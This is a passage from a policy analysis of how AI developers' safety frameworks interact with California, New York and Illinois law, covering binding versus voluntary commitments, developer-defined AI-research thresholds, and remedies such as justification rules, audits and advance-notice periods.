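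- **It remains in the compliance framework.** Anthropic would then still have a legal duty to keep a promise that it had publicly withdrawn.

The first possibility is the most likely. Anthropic kept its policy voluntary so that it could go beyond legal requirements, and it had little reason to put its most demanding promise in the binding document.

Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 ensured that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition intensified, but in February it dropped the pause commitment, citing competition as a reason. Read closely, the December statement was about transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models, which SB 53 does make compulsory. Anthropic also dropped the commitment openly, publishing the new policy and explaining it at length. But if the pause commitment was only in the voluntary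 policy, it was Anthropic's own rule on publishing changes, not SB 53, that ensured the public would hear about it.

### When a cross-reference could make the voluntary policy binding

If a compliance framework refers readers to the voluntary policy, it may be unclear whether the company has a legal duty to follow both. American courts face a similar problem when a contract mentions another document. They generally treat that document as part of the contract only if the contract clearly shows that the parties intended this, so a passing mention is not enough.

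In the introduction to its compliance framework, OpenAI writes that this document and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices". The state could argue that SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its documented protocols, and that OpenAI has identified both documents as containing them. OpenAI could answer that the same introduction designates only "this FGF" as its framework under the act. The introduction also describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, including where its practices exceed legal requirements. OpenAI has the better argument, because it distinguishes the two documents in order to keep the Preparedness Framework outside the legal duty.

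The reference in section 6 is narrower but gives the state a stronger case. After describing who is responsible for managing risk, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance. If OpenAI relies on Appendix B to complete that description, a court could reasonably treat the appendix as part of the framework. Even then, only OpenAI's decision-making procedures would become binding, and not the duty to halt development, which is in another part of the Preparedness Framework.

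If a court treated part of the Preparedness Framework as binding, a material change to that part would also modify the compliance framework, so OpenAI would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. The new wording would then bind OpenAI in place of the old, because the compliance framework does not name a version of the Preparedness Framework. If the court treated the whole document as binding, that would include the competitor clause, so critics who want courts to enforce OpenAI's stricter promises would have to accept its exceptions too.

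The voluntary policy could also influence a court case without becoming binding. OpenAI promises in its compliance framework to "sufficiently minimize" unacceptable risks but does not define the phrase. The same phrase appears in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which has an appendix of example safeguards and ways to test them. A court could use the appendix as evidence of what OpenAI considers sufficient. This would make the promise less vague, at least until OpenAI rewrote the appendix.

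Anthropic's footnote points in the opposite direction, referring readers of the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. It shows them where to find the company's legal commitments but gives them no reason to think the voluntary policy is one of those commitments.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards", although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' commitments, alleged that OpenAI had left out one of those safeguards and so violated SB 53.

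When the dispute described in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) arose, OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, and Nolan treats the Preparedness Framework as the binding text. The dispute was about the cybersecurity row of that framework's table of thresholds, which describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity capability, the list includes safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) for large-scale internal deployment. According to the risk column, a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction.

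OpenAI argued that the condition about autonomy also applied to the safeguard. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

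The wording supports The Midas Project's reading. OpenAI included the condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards. The framework's row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model reaches High in any tracked category. Calvin, who had read the same documents, said they did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one lacked the ability.

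OpenAI's interpretation is still plausible. Cybersecurity is the only category whose High level calls for safeguards against misalignment, and the sentence about autonomy seems to explain why. If a model cannot act alone for long, that reason mostly no longer applies. The text also ties the safeguard to large-scale internal use, so whether OpenAI violated it would depend partly on how widely its staff used the model, not just on the public release.

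OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending its framework. If it had added "only for models with long-range autonomy" to the list of safeguards before it used the model, it would have complied with the new text and owed the public a justification within 30 days. By interpreting the old text instead, it reached the same result without modifying the framework. An interpretation also excuses earlier conduct, because it implies that the words always had that meaning, whereas an amendment changes a company's duties only from then on. Calvin objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release.

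OpenAI did disclose its interpretation with the model, which gave outsiders something to challenge. But under SB 53 only the Attorney General can take such a challenge to court, and the office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, the state did not appear to have announced any action under SB 53 over the release. The Midas Project lists the case under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and complains that companies write the standards by which others judge them.

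The compliance framework OpenAI published in May does not require misalignment safeguards at a particular cybersecurity tier. If OpenAI released a similar model today, critics could not base the same claim on the framework's binding text. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework until May, the company removed the disputed safeguard from its legal duties by designating a different document, without editing the old one.

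### Assessing models under the wrong document

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, this time about the new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times by failing to publish risk tiers. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In its reports on the models, OpenAI did not mention the compliance framework's tiers and instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, and that the compliance framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

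In its compliance framework, OpenAI says it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers for manipulation and does not attach particular safeguards to any tier. This is less than Forlini describes, since he says the framework assigns each model a tier in all four risk categories, with different mitigations for each tier. OpenAI also does not expressly promise to publish each model's tier. For cybersecurity, it could argue that Astra's Critical designation gives readers the same information as tier 3, since the two definitions nearly match.

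The allegation is stronger for loss of control. OpenAI's compliance framework states that the company estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessments under that framework when it deploys a new model. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control as a whole, so a report based on it may not fully cover the risk. The February dispute was about a safeguard that OpenAI had moved into its voluntary policy, whereas here OpenAI allegedly followed the voluntary policy and neglected the binding one.

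### Why companies promise less in binding documents

A company has less reason to make a specific promise if it will struggle to withdraw it. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to have an outside laboratory test every new model, and expects to gain $5 million from the trust this would create. It sees a 20% chance that the test will become obsolete, after which each further month of testing would cost $10 million in delays. If it can amend its framework within a month, the expected cost is $2 million (20% of $10 million), so it makes the promise. If an amendment takes six months, the expected cost rises to $12 million, and the developer promises only "appropriate testing". A rule meant to protect the promise has discouraged the company from making it. (The figures are invented.)

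Penalties also give a company a reason to avoid detailed promises, even when it can amend them freely, because it may notice a problem only after it has released a model. California lets OpenAI amend its compliance framework in a day, so slow amendments cannot explain why the framework is so general. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and wrote that the company "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI had just been through the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which arose from one line in a detailed table. This does not prove that fear of penalties shaped the new text, since a document that also serves as a public summary for the EU would probably be short anyway.

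A binding document with little detail may still be worth more than a detailed policy that the company can revoke. Anthropic's pause commitment was much more demanding than OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, but Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had to pause. OpenAI's promise is backed by penalties. If OpenAI released a model after its own assessment found the remaining risk unacceptable, the Attorney General would have a clear case. General wording also needs fewer amendments, because new tests and safeguards can fit within it.

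This defence depends on whether anyone could prove a violation. OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable, so in practice its promise may prohibit only a release that its own staff had judged too dangerous. A short document could do better if it contained a few precise duties, such as a ban on releasing any model before an outside laboratory has tested its misuse filters. A separate voluntary policy also has some value, because the company can try ambitious commitments there that it would never accept as legal duties, and employees and journalists can still hold it to them.

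Voluntary promises can also have legal consequences outside the framework duty. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and it wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up related profits (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

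A deception claim punishes a company for misleading people about its conduct, so it would not stop a developer from openly withdrawing a promise and then following the weaker policy. But if California wins, companies may become as cautious in their voluntary policies as they are in their compliance frameworks.

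## When a government trigger depends on a threshold the developer can rewrite

The framework duties discussed so far bind only the developer. If a law also ties a government power, such as the power to inspect, to a threshold in the developer's own framework, the developer can delay or prevent government involvement by rewriting a definition.

The main case is AI that automates AI research. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warns that a major acceleration in research could bring new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight practices could identify them. A company would use such a system mostly internally, so the government might not learn of it unless the company had to report it. Companies also find the threshold for this capability hard to define, and Anthropic has worded it five different ways since October 2024.

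### Proposals that link state action to a capability threshold

In July 2025, California considered a requirement close to a trigger. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, committee amendments to SB 53 required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded them and document their response. Developers would have chosen the thresholds. The enacted law does not separately require them to announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

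A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, who writes on AI policy, gives developers a similar role. It defines a "safety and security framework" as a developer's documented policy that sets capability thresholds and the criteria for pausing training or deployment. If a legislature tied a government power to those thresholds, the developer could change when that power applies by revising its policy.

Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted a bill that would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department of dangerous model capabilities, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. Developers would have more control over when they had to report if they were the ones who decided which capabilities were dangerous.

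Other recent proposals use triggers that the developer cannot rewrite. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants developers to file confidential federal reports every quarter on the automation of AI research. The date triggers this reporting duty, so no one has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

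OpenAI also published a proposal for federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on threshold definitions, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress filled those gaps by referring to company frameworks, it would create a trigger that developers could rewrite.

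### How companies have worded the threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy on 15 October 2024, in version 2.0. A model reached the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a measure of AI progress that combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods.

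On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic turned the two tests into separate levels. Automating the entry-level job became AI R&D-4, which required the ASL-3 security standard and an affirmative case about the model's risks. Dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling had averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model reached AI R&D-5 if two years of such growth, or roughly 1,000-fold, happened or seemed likely to happen in one year.

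Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the entry-level test. Anthropic kept one threshold, which a model would reach once the company determined that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. The consequences of reaching it also became lighter. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic committed only to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic replaced that wording with two alternative tests. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic presented the update on its website mainly as a clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive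 changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, tightened the acceleration test by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly to research. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI originally treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. In April 2025 it made self-improvement a category of its own, with two levels:

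- **High.** The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its High standard for security.
- **Critical.** The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it cuts the time needed for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months. Reaching this level triggers OpenAI's duty to halt development.

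*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late, because seven months at five times the normal pace would amount to almost three years of progress before the company had to stop. It also says that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or how long "several months" is. In the same framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached a Critical level. A legislature that adopted this threshold would therefore be relying on a definition that OpenAI planned to revise before it applied.

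The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also has two levels for machine-learning research, one for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and one for models that could fully automate a Google research team's work at a comparable cost. Amazon has a single threshold. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a model reaches it when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that will pose severe risks.

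If a law referred to "the developer's AI research threshold", OpenAI might have to notify the government about a model that works like a good assistant, while Amazon could wait until a model had replaced its researchers. The law might not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic at all, because both put these thresholds in their voluntary policies rather than their compliance frameworks.

### The same model under successive definitions

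Suppose a state requires a developer to notify it within 72 hours when a model reaches "the developer's AI research threshold". Suppose also that a company copies each of Anthropic's definitions into its legal framework on the day Anthropic adopts it. The company's model can do everything its entry-level researchers do, but the company still needs its senior scientists.

On 23 February 2026, the company must notify the state because the model meets the definition of AI R&D-4. The next day, the company adopts the definition in version 3.0, which a model meets only if it could fit two years of progress into one. The company measures progress on an index that rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, so the new definition requires a rise of 20 points a year. With the model's help, the index is now rising by only 11. The company no longer has to notify the state, although the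 model has not changed.

The later versions require two more numbers. The index never rose faster than 12 points a year before AI contributed to research. Without AI, it would now rise by only 5 points a year because a chip shortage has slowed the company down.

| Definition | Test applied to the model | Result | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1, March 2025 (AI R&D-4) | Can it do an entry-level researcher's job? | Yes | Yes |
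| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Is progress at least 20 points a year (twice the 2018–2024 average)? | No, 11 | No |
| Version 3.1, April 2026 | Is progress at least 10 points a year (twice the current pace without AI)? | Yes, 11 | Yes |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Is progress at least 10 points and also at least 24 (twice the fastest earlier pace)? | No, 11 | No |

(The figures are invented. The example assumes that the company accepts the remaining conditions in version 3.1, including that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.)

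Anthropic aimed the July revision at almost exactly this case. It said it would not treat the threshold as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The factors slowing research might keep canceling out the help from AI, so there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. The new wording better fits Anthropic's purpose for the threshold, which was to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

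A government might still want to know about the model, because AI now accounts for more than half of the company's progress and the pace could jump when the chip shortage ends. Anthropic had no reason to consider a notification law when it revised a voluntary policy, but a state that borrowed the policy's definition would no longer be notified.

The law in the example also had a drafting problem before any revision. Version 2.1 had two AI research levels, and the law did not specify which one applied. The company could argue that the only level that counted was AI R&D-5, which the model had not reached.

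### Changing the test or the standard of proof

A developer can also prevent a trigger from applying by changing how it treats uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if the definition of the capability stays the same. Under version 2.1 of its framework, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it promised to act as though the model had crossed. From version 3.0 onwards, the AI research threshold applies when Anthropic determines that a model has met it. If a company's experts thought there was a 40% chance that a model had crossed, the company would have to treat it as having crossed under the old rule, but the experts probably would not determine that it had crossed under the new one.

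Developers are often unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, several announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra about three and a half weeks before it designated the model as Critical. A law that required notice once OpenAI could no longer rule out the threshold would have applied that much earlier than a law triggered by the designation.

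Under version 2.1, Anthropic could rule out both AI research levels by showing that a model could not yet perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This test was cautious because a model would pass it well before it could automate research. A developer that replaced this test with a much harder one could also declare more models safely below the threshold.

OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Its framework does not list those scores, so OpenAI could change them without amending the document. It may need to, since tests go out of date as models improve. But if a law requires a justification only when the framework changes, OpenAI would not have to explain the new scores.

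### Deciding that a model has not reached the threshold

Even if the definition and tests stay the same, someone has to interpret the results. OpenAI bases its decisions on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. In April 2025, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had judged o3 and o4-mini to be below the High level for self-improvement. Anthropic similarly determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4.

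Both decisions may have been correct. But the prospect of an inspection or costly safeguards gives a company a reason to prefer a lower rating, and outsiders usually cannot repeat its tests on an unreleased model. They may have even less evidence for judging AI research capabilities than for judging other risks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 for which no outside evaluator tested the model.

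A state could punish a developer for hiding that its model had crossed a threshold, but it would have to prove that the model had crossed it. This would be difficult under a definition like the one in version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, which compares actual progress with the progress the company would have made without AI. Nobody can observe the progress without AI, and the company has the best data for estimating it.

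### Repairing the trigger

A legislature could use a fixed reference, for example by requiring notice when a model reaches AI R&D-4 as Anthropic defined it on 31 March 2025. But the law would then keep any mistakes in that version. A state that had written the April 2026 wording into law would still be using a test that Anthropic corrected three months later. The meaning of fixed wording can also change. If Anthropic stopped hiring entry-level researchers, or gave them much harder work, it would be unclear what AI R&D-4 required. A state would also need to choose a version for every developer, including those that have no comparable threshold.

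Writing the definition into the law would solve that last problem, because every developer would have the same threshold. The legislature would then have to keep the definition up to date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, advises policymakers to ensure that they can adjust thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. The legislature could let an agency make these changes, but the agency would need staff who understand AI research well enough to resist a company's claim that the definition is obsolete. The law should also specify the standard of proof. Otherwise, a developer could accept the state's definition and then require overwhelming evidence before applying it.

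A look-back rule would apply the trigger if a model met any version of the developer's threshold from the past year. If the company in the example finished its model on 1 August 2026, it would have to notify the state, because the model meets both AI R&D-4 and the April 2026 definition, and both were in force at some point in the previous 12 months. If it finished the model on 1 August 2027 and had kept the July 2026 wording, it would not have to notify the state. The rule would therefore delay the effect of a weaker definition by a year, giving the state time to respond.

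This rule lets the developer correct its framework without requiring the state to write a definition. But the developer must test its models against several definitions at once, and an honest correction takes a year to have full effect. The rule also gives developers a reason to start with a high threshold. It should cover tests and standards of proof too, because otherwise a developer could keep the old definition and make it harder to meet.

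Computing power is the easiest outside measure to use because a developer knows roughly how much it will need before training begins and cannot change the figure by reinterpreting a test. But computing power is a poor guide to whether a model can automate research. Anthropic estimated 35-fold yearly growth for 2018 to 2024, with computing power contributing a factor of 4.2, more efficient algorithms 2.8, and improvements after training 3. A company could therefore make large gains through better methods without using more computing power for training.

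Independent evaluation would make the trigger less dependent on the developer's judgement. The critique of OpenAI's threshold suggests a halt once an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has reached two months. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This threshold would be more precise than a "generational" improvement, but evaluators would need many tasks that take people months, and those are expensive to create and check. Evaluators also need access to models that companies keep secret, and they must not depend on the companies for income.

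| Repair | If the developer rewrites the definition | If it changes the test or standard of proof | If it misjudges the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Old definition still applies | Helps only if the reference includes tests and proof | No help | Keeps old mistakes |
| Definition in the law | No effect on the trigger | Helps only if the law covers tests and proof | No help | Needs public expertise and regular updates |
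| One-year look-back | Old definition applies for another year | Helps only if the rule covers tests and proof | No help | Several definitions to test at once |
| Computing power | No effect on the trigger | No effect on the trigger | Little room for judgement | Weak link to the actual danger |
| Independent evaluation | Helps only if the evaluator uses its own or the state's definition | Evaluator chooses the test | Evaluator decides | Expensive, and requires secret access |

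A law can combine these measures. Anthropic's proposal to Congress uses computing power to decide which models need testing, and uses independent evaluations to assess the danger. Under ARI's blueprint, the government could go to court to block or halt a system's development, internal deployment or outside use if other safeguards failed. Covering internal deployment matters because a model that automates research can do most of its work before any customer sees it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy a dangerous model without safeguards covered use inside the company. A trigger that copied such wording could miss the main risk, which is internal use.

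How precise a trigger must be depends on what the government does once it is met. An unnecessary notice means some extra paperwork for a company, while an unnecessary halt could set its work back by months. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses a government-led project to build very powerful AI, recommends reporting a capability well before its risks become unacceptable, with especially cautious thresholds while the science of evaluation is immature. The same reasoning supports a low or even automatic trigger for reports, such as ARI's quarterly filings, and a trigger defined in law and confirmed by an independent finding for restrictions. In the worked example, the government could have learned from a quarterly report that AI had raised the company's yearly progress from 5 points to 11, whichever definition the company was using at the time.

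## Requiring justification and advance notice

A better trigger protects the government's powers, but it doesn't address the problem of a developer loosening its own duties. The two lightest remedies for that problem let the developer make any change it likes, as long as it explains the change (a justification rule) or announces it some time before the new text takes effect (a notice rule). The three state laws already require a justification for material modifications, but not advance notice.

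### What a justification can do

A justification gives other people a claim to check, which they would not have if a developer published only its new framework. Suppose the developer writes that it dropped a test because its staff had built a better one. A journalist can ask to see the new test, an employee who knows it does not exist can alert the Attorney General, and the state can sue over a false statement. Some companies may also abandon changes they would be embarrassed to explain, although outsiders would rarely hear about those.

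Publishing a revision also lets experts assess it. After OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, some experts praised its clearer risk categories, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular use. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. Adler had a point, because a company may have to test the model to find such a reason.

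But criticism cannot stop a change. OpenAI does not appear to have altered the footnote since, and it did not restore persuasion to the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic strengthened outside review of its Risk Reports, perhaps partly because of criticism, but it did not restore its pause commitment.

### What a demanding rule would ask for

The state laws require only "a justification", so a single sentence might satisfy them. A stricter rule could start by requiring the developer to publish the old and new wording side by side and mark every difference, including those in footnotes and appendices. This would take little work. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, and OpenAI already promises a changelog for its compliance framework.

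The developer should also state whether it expects the change to raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe, roughly by how much, and on what evidence. It may answer that it expects no effect, but it would have to commit to that answer, which critics could test against later events.

Readers also need to know which models the change affects. A developer could list each model it plans to release or use internally in the next six months that would have faced different requirements under the old text. The list would show whether the developer had removed a safeguard just before it would have applied to a model. A developer that wanted to keep its plans secret could leave out the models' names and state only how many there are and which requirements no longer apply to them.

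The last requirement would be for the company to report whether any of its safety reviewers objected, and why. These reviewers have seen evidence that outsiders have not. The report should omit their names, because they might otherwise keep their objections to themselves. Even so, a company could discourage its staff from putting objections in writing, which makes this the easiest requirement to evade.

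A US court might treat some of these requirements more strictly than others. The law firm Akerman explains that courts are lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but often stricter when a law makes them take positions in a public debate. Akerman thinks the framework duty in Illinois's SB 315 looks factual. A comparison of two texts and a list of models would be factual too. A forecast of how a revision affects catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, so a company would have a better chance of successfully challenging a requirement to provide one. A legislature could reduce that chance by asking instead for the company's existing internal assessment of the change, if it made one.

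### Testing two published explanations

Neither Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 nor OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 rewrite would fully meet any of these requirements.

| Requirement | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new text side by side | No | Partly: a changelog without the old wording |
| Expected effect on risk | No | Partly: reasons for some changes imply little effect |
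| Models about to be affected | Partly: a general statement about timing | Partly: one model named as an example |
| Dissent from internal reviewers | No | No |

In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic described the old policy in general terms and linked to the new one. The post explained "if-then" commitments but never used the word "pause", so a reader could finish it without learning that Anthropic had withdrawn its most prominent commitment.

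OpenAI's changelog was more specific about its main changes, but Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it because it was incomplete. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention the rule on fine-tuned models that Adler criticised. Anyone checking his complaint had to find the framework that OpenAI (2023) published in December 2023 and compare it with the new one. The policy archive AGORA has a copy of the older framework, but warns that it may omit footnotes and tables. OpenAI made this change in a footnote, so a comparison based on such a copy could easily miss it.

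Anthropic candidly explained why its old policy had not worked as it hoped, but did not estimate whether the new policy would make a catastrophe more or less likely. It credited the old requirements with pushing it to build better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, and it expected the non-binding goals in its new roadmap to push its staff in the same way. But it offered no evidence that a goal it is allowed to miss works as well as a requirement it must meet before a launch. If Anthropic had been required to describe the new policy's effect on risk, it would have had to address the missing evidence.

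A good rule should also require the company to describe an alternative it rejected, as the post did. Anthropic considered keeping the higher safety levels but defining their safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, and decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That helps readers understand the choice, though Anthropic did not discuss any stricter alternatives.

OpenAI gave reasons for individual changes, and some of these imply how the change would affect risk. It removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which implies that removing them had no effect on risk. Its reasons for no longer tracking nuclear weapons as a main category are harder to assess. It pointed out that building a weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment, which is a reason to think that an AI model adds little danger. It also pointed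 out that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information, which makes the danger harder to measure but doesn't reduce it. A company required to state the expected effect on risk would have to separate these two arguments.

Both companies were vague about upcoming models. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, which suggests that no model was about to benefit, but it named no upcoming models. OpenAI's announcement listed six earlier releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but not o3 or o4-mini, which the company released the next day. The framework gives o3 as an example of a model it covers but does not explain which requirements had changed for it. Neither company's post mentions disagreement among reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell whether everyone agreed or the company overruled someone.

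### What Illinois's audit adds

Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028 and cover the act's entire section on frameworks, including the rule on material modifications. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

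An auditor with dated copies of a framework can check whether the developer followed the version in force at the time. Suppose a developer skips a required outside test on 3 March and deletes the requirement on 10 March. Someone who reads the framework in December will find no mention of the test, but the auditor can report that the developer broke its framework for a week.

The auditor can also check that the developer published a justification within 30 days. If the developer published none because it considered the change immaterial, the auditor can disagree, since the developer complied only if the change was in fact immaterial. An auditor may be the only outsider who sees such a change, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the audit report shows that a required justification is missing.

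The act does not let the auditor judge whether a justification is good. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied", and the developer complies by publishing a justification, however weak. Any of the auditor's recommendations must concern the developer's policies and processes for ensuring compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the duty as an "annual compliance audit".

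The auditor can, however, check whether the justification is true, because the audited section also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a developer claims that new experiments made a safeguard unnecessary, the auditor can ask to see them. If the experiments are unconvincing, the developer still passes as long as it described them accurately.

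Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It has a similar 30-day justification rule, but it bans misleading omissions as well as misleading statements. This would have made it easier to sue a company that explained its minor changes at length and left out the most important one. The bill also requires auditors to report any part of a company's plan that is too unclear for them to judge compliance, which would have discouraged revisions that replace a precise duty with a vague one.

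Didech's bill would also have required developers to write plans that, if successfully carried out, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, a standard that SB 315 lacks. Under that standard, the Attorney General could have challenged a revised plan on its merits, even if the developer had justified it on time.

Some industry groups thought that even SB 315's narrower audit went too far. The Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill because Illinois had not yet established standards or qualified evaluators, according to Akerman. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". These objections are weak against checking dates and versions, which any competent auditor can do, but much stronger against asking an auditor to decide whether a company had good enough reasons to drop a safeguard,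 because auditors have no agreed standard for that. Any audit rule also carries some legal risk. WSGR Data Advisor reported in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California and New York laws, but that Illinois's audit might make its law a more likely target.

The audit also comes late. If a developer removes a safeguard in January, the auditor may not report until December, and the developer then has another 30 days to publish the findings. By then, the developer may have released several models under the weaker framework.

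### How a notice period changes incentives

Under an advance notice rule, the old text continues to bind the developer during the waiting period. This matters most when a safeguard is holding up a release. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 June but needs another 45 days to finish a monitoring system that its framework requires. Under current law, it can delete the requirement and release the model the same day. If the law required 60 days' notice, a deletion announced on 1 June could not take effect until 31 July, so the developer could release the model sooner by finishing the monitoring system, which would be ready on 16 July.

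For longer delays, a notice period reduces the incentive to amend the framework but doesn't remove it. If the monitoring system needed another 180 days, amending the framework would bring the release forward by 180 days under current law and by 120 days with the notice period.

A developer that foresees the problem could announce in early April that it intends to drop the requirement in June, and then release the model on time. But it would have to tell its employees, customers and regulators two months before dropping the safeguard, while they could still persuade it to change its mind. Developers might also announce many loose amendments in advance and adopt only those they turned out to need. A legislature could prevent this by making a notice expire if the developer does not adopt the change within, say, 30 days of the earliest permitted date.

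A 60-day notice rule would have affected some past revisions of the voluntary policies more than others. Anthropic would have had to announce its narrower security standard by 23 March 2025 to use it when releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. If it had announced the change on 14 May, it would have had to meet the old standard or delay the release until 13 July. OpenAI would have had to assess o3 for persuasion unless it had published its new framework by mid-February. It was already working on the revision then, so it might have been able to give notice early enough.

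With a two-month notice period, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would have taken effect on 25 April 2026 instead of 24 February. Since Anthropic was acting early, the wait should have caused it little difficulty. Researchers could have compared the old and new versions while Anthropic could still revise the draft.

### Section 205 of the Federal Power Act

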